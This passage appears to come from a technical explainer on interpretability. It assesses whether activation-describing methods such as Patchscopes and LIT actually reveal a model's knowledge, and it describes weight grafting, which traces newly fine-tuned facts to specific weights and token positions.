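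One test from earlier studies asks for facts such as a country's currency. On this test, Patchscopes and LIT, two methods for describing a model's activations, did no better than a model that saw only the original text. For Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text-only model both got 64% right, while Patchscopes got 38%. For Ministral, the text-only model beat both methods. Success on this test therefore doesn't require any information from inside the model being described.

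The second model may not need the original text. Li and colleagues trained a program to reconstruct the text from the activations, then had a model answer the questions using the reconstruction. With activations from every word, this method did about as well as LIT on most of the questions. The activations contained the question, and the second model could have answered it from its own knowledge.

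For a stricter test, the researchers trained the first model on facts about invented people, such as their countries and favourite foods. In one version, these details fitted what someone might guess from the names, and LIT got 72% of the countries right. When they shuffled the details between people, LIT got 3% right. When the names and details were both made up, both methods scored zero on everything. The first model had learned those details, so a description that leaves something out is poor evidence that the model doesn't know it.

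They then taught the invented facts to the second model as well. The table shows the average accuracy over the six kinds of detail, depending on whether the first model had learned them too:

| Method | First model had learned the facts | First model had not |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 35% | 37% |
| LIT | 24% | 27% |

The descriptions were about as accurate when there was nothing to find. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful method should have scored zero in the right-hand column. That is a little strict, since each detail had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes gets several guesses. But the comparison between the columns doesn't depend on exactly how often guesses are right by chance, so a correct description here was practically no evidence about the first model.

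These experiments used models with about 8 billion weights, and better methods may exist. Sutradhar and Roger mention two candidates from 2026, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. Anyone using them to claim that a model knows something could run the same two checks, giving the describing model only the text in one and activations from a model that never learned the fact in the other.

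### Tracing a fact to fine-tuned weights

Weight grafting avoids adding a second trained reader. It compares two copies of one model, the original and a version fine-tuned on new facts, and finds out which of the changed weights produce the new answer. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, used it on facts about which actors appeared together in invented films:

1. Give the original model a prompt that names one actor and stops just before the other.
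2. Choose some positions in the prompt. At those positions, run the model with the fine-tuned weights, and use the original weights everywhere else.
3. Check whether the right actor is among the five most probable next tokens.
4. Repeat with other positions, or with only some of the weights.

Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except on those tokens left accuracy close to zero. The model therefore seems to add the new fact to its representation of the actor while reading the name, look the fact up just before answering, or both.

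The researchers also wanted to separate learning a fact from learning the kind of sentence that expresses it. Models that learn "A starred with B" often can't complete "B starred with A", so the researchers trained one model on sentences in only one order and another on sentences in both orders. The first model learned the task but not the relationship in the order they tested. In Gemma and Llama, most of what the second model gained was in the feedforward networks of the later layers and the matrices that process the output of attention.

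Grafting clearly shows where the content came from. The prompt stays the same and the original model fails, so any success must come from the fine-tuned weights. The method requires access to both the original and fine-tuned models, so it can't be used in most disputes over commercial models. It also can't trace a fact learned in the original training unless someone kept a copy of the model from before it learned that fact.

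The results were weaker on more natural material. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 films released after the model, the same two places together still restored most of the accuracy, but each alone restored less than it had with the invented films. The method also detects a fact only by its effect on the next token, so it would miss facts that the model could recognise but would never state, like some of those Gekhman and colleagues found.
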